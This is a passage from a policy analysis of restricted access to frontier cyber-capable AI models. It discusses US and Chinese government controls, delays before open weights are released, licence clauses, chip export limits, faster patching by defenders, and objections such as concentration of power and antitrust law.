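The government has also used compulsion. RUSI recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 that afternoon, without specific details of the security concern, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) quoted. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

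The order showed that a government can recall a closed model at short notice. But it applied to only one company, and defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks along with everyone else.

Other developers noticed, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

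Formal licensing would be harder. The law and policy journal Just Security argues that courts would quickly block compulsory permits unless a statute supported them. A rule against publishing weights would also invite a free-speech challenge. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it is an open question whether it also protects weights.

The Chinese government could do far more than the US government to improve the regime's odds of survival, because Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not serving foreign users through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and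 would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

Because of the exemption, the draft does not affect GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Their successors are not public yet, so the licensing step could in principle give Beijing a veto over them. The example reaches 80% only if the chance that Beijing lets either company publish a successor within six months is below 15%.

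The signs of how Beijing would use a veto are mixed. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US–China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that China might come to find Mythos-level models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that China already requires security reviews before public AI services launch. But it also reports that the security minister, Chen Yixin, criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems". According to The Next Web, Chinese rules target political content more than catastrophic misuse.

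### Delays before the weights come out

An open-weight developer that won't keep its weights closed might still agree to delay releasing them, since it can sell hosted access in the meantime. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is the main precedent. Z.ai promised to hold the weights for two weeks but released them after eleven days, on 25 August, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian firm noze. Counting to that date, the Mythos restriction lasted 140 days instead of 143.

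Moonshot had also allowed itself eleven days between announcing Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. So the safety reason Z.ai gave for its hold was new, but the hold may not have lengthened the lag. By 2 September people had downloaded the full model more than 94,000 times.

If both open-weight suppliers in the example added two weeks to their usual schedule, the restriction's chance of lasting would rise from 46% to 52%. Ten weeks would bring it to about 80%, and three months to 94%. A three-month wait would make the number of open-weight suppliers irrelevant, as long as they all kept to it. If only one of the two waited, the chance could never exceed 66%.

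An agreed 90-day hold on releasing weights would at least be familiar, because there is already a 90-day convention for disclosing software flaws. The developer would have to vet the users of its hosted model during that time, or attackers could subscribe. Most of the burden would fall on small companies and academics who rely on open weights. The obvious weakness is that a developer that ignored the agreement would get the attention, and perhaps the customers, that the others gave up.

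GLM-5.3's licence does much less than the hold. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reproduces its security-review clause for large hosting companies, and noze describes the rest as almost word for word the permissive MIT licence. The clause also covers companies that sell fine-tuning, and it counts their affiliates' revenue towards the $10 billion threshold. Z.ai decides what the review involves. Companies that build the model into a finished product are exempt, as are those that only relay requests to somebody else's servers. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a plain MIT licence.

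The clause could therefore make a very large cloud company check its customers, which might deter a casual attacker. But it doesn't change when the weights come out or who can copy them, so q stays the same.

Liability could change q by raising m, the value a supplier places on keeping the restriction. If the yearly discount factor is 0.9 and defecting would be profitable for one year, a 10% risk of damages worth ten times the market's yearly profit would give a supplier with no restricted sales just enough reason to stay. But victims could rarely prove which open model an attacker had used. If they could prove it in one case out of ten, the damages would have to be a hundred times the market's yearly profit to deter suppliers as much. American courts would also struggle to collect from a company in Beijing. Liability is more promising against American developers and the cloud companies that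 host open models.

The regime could also give outsiders a share of its profits. On the same assumptions, 10% of the restricted market would be enough to keep a supplier that cares only about money in the regime. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai already planned to limit its most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Brand and Lambert see leading Chinese developers becoming more restrictive generally. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires a commercial agreement from anyone who sells hosting or fine-tuning. These companies evidently want to earn money from serving their models, so they have revenue at stake.

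Alibaba has moved the other way and published the largest version of Qwen. The US government is also unlikely to sponsor such a deal, because it just barred every foreign national from Anthropic's best models. A Chinese scheme with Chinese customers seems more plausible than Alibaba joining an American one.

### Slowing the followers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the US government extended the limits to rented computing, aiming to close a loophole that let Chinese companies rent American chips they couldn't buy. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need extra licences, decided case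 by case. The rule is too recent to have affected any published lag.

The older controls have not kept followers far behind, since the published lags are still only months long and show no consistent trend. Those lags don't show how far behind followers would have been without controls. The controls probably do slow followers somewhat, because computing power explains most of the difference between leading and trailing models, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip bans troubled his company more than money did. But the observed lags already include this delay. Only tighter controls would add to the lag, and in the example they would have to add about ten weeks.

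The release of GLM-5.3 suggests that this would be difficult. Z.ai built it on GLM-5.2's base model, so a control that blocked only new base models would not have stopped it. Further training also takes many chips, but a company can build up to it gradually. Noze points out that GLM-5.3 came with instructions for running it on Huawei's Ascend processors. RUSI notes that Chinese companies are catching up in chip development, and each new restriction gives them another reason to do so. The controls also cost American chipmakers sales and burden data centres in countries that have done nothing wrong.

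Limits on distillation have a similarly uncertain record. The strictest is to keep a model off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, yet GLM-5.3 still arrived in under five months. For models on general sale, Anthropic closes suspicious accounts, but its count of Alibaba's exchanges rose more than fivefold between June and September. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have got better at detecting it. Stricter identity checks might add a few weeks to the lag, though this is a guess. Every honest customer would also have to go through them.

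### Giving defenders a shorter job

A shorter window makes the restriction more likely to last even if no supplier can be persuaded to cooperate. The six-month estimate for critical software included three months to write and ship patches and two to install them. Cutting each step to six weeks would shorten W to about 3.8 months and raise the restriction's chance of lasting to 82%.

Six weeks is close to the median time organisations already take to patch a flaw fully, so the difficulty is getting the slower half to speed up. That deadline looks feasible for companies that own their code, but volunteers with a queue of unchecked reports would need help. The June order set up a clearinghouse, launched by the White House in July, to coordinate scanning, validate flaws and decide which patches come first. If it sends maintainers one checked report instead of several doubtful ones, it will relieve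 the bottleneck that Anthropic identified.

Defenders can also start earlier. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the launch. If Glasswing's partners had received it then, and rivals had kept to the same dates, the effect would have been the same as lengthening the lag by six weeks, which in the example raises the odds from 46% to 66%. But Anthropic was still testing the model, so it probably could not have given partners the full six weeks.

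The government's preview period could have the opposite effect. If a developer made other defenders wait 30 days while officials examined a finished model, followers would keep working in the meantime. In the example, losing a month of the head start cuts the chance from 46% to about 34%. The government could avoid that loss by using the month to look for flaws in critical software, or by giving the most important defenders access at the same time.

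A regime can combine measures. For example, shortening the window, W, by five weeks and getting open-weight developers to release five weeks later would together give it an 82% chance of surviving. For open-source software in general, however, W would have to fall from two years to about four months, and no proposal so far comes close to that. A regime can instead protect a short list of open-source programs, chosen in advance, while the rest catch up later.

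### The case against restriction

Some critics think controlled access is futile. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that restricting a model doesn't restrict the capability. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's launch, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle obtained comparable results on the same code with older open-weight models, and Aisle ran many of them in parallel. The Japanese developer Sakana AI also reported that its system, Fugu, matched Mythos. If that is right, the lag was only weeks, which is too short for any realistic window.

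R Street's examples show only that defenders without access to a restricted model can start work with cheaper ones. Vidoc and Aisle searched code in which Anthropic had already reported flaws, which is easier than searching without knowing whether there is anything to find. The model's ability to find flaws also wasn't Anthropic's main reason for restricting it.

**Concentration of power** is a harder objection to answer, because reducing the number of separate release decisions gives control to fewer people. The Center for American Progress warns that, under secret rules, a president could give early access to one political party's committee and refuse the other's, or hold back a company's model while a favoured competitor released its own. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of the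 preview, so the big companies know rules that their smaller rivals don't. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished in September, and The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details in early November. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, recounts that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that early restrictions on open models would leave the market to a few large companies with closed models.

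Much of this is an objection to secrecy and discretion, which a regime could do without. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants Congress to attach disclosure, judicial review and possibly an override. RUSI contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which gives regulators access to models under published legal powers. Publishing who decides, the grounds for decisions and the right of appeal would not help attackers. It is more reasonable to keep the exact test threshold secret, because a developer who knew it could tune a model to score just below it. Some concentration would remain even with these changes, which is a reason to prefer shorter windows and faster patching where they are enough.

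**Small defenders** lose out if access goes first to large companies. Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face's experience with American guardrails supports it. Anthropic's lowest tier now accepts individuals, and the June order calls for agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access where appropriate. Each extra user adds some risk of a leak, but giving many vetted users access is still much less risky than one more open release.

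**Competition law** limits what suppliers can agree among themselves. An agreement between rivals not to sell to certain customers can be illegal under the US Sherman Act, even if the rivals mean well. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. EU law is somewhat more flexible, since it can exempt an agreement that benefits consumers and restricts competition no more than necessary.

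Suppliers face less antitrust risk if each sets its own vetting rules and they share only warnings about threats. Each would benefit from proof that the others are still vetting, but sharing customer lists would be risky, so an independent auditor could check instead. In the United States, the Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. That protection requires more government involvement, which brings back the worry about concentration.

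The last objection is that restrictions **push users towards foreign open-weight models**. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) found that the June restrictions were increasing companies' interest in open alternatives. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could hand Chinese rivals a victory, and noted that OpenAI didn't want government-controlled access to become the long-term default. R Street expects developers in Jakarta or Nairobi to avoid a technology that Washington can switch off. Lost customers also affect the regime, because their spending helps followers train their next model sooner.

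Interest in migrating may not lead to migration, and most of this reaction was to a sudden worldwide shutdown. Vetting access to hacking tools affects far fewer people, since ordinary customers can buy Fable for everything else. Officials have also considered discouraging American companies from using Chinese models through procurement limits, security warnings or the Commerce Department's Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Such measures might protect American sales, but they would not stop a criminal who already has the weights from using the model.
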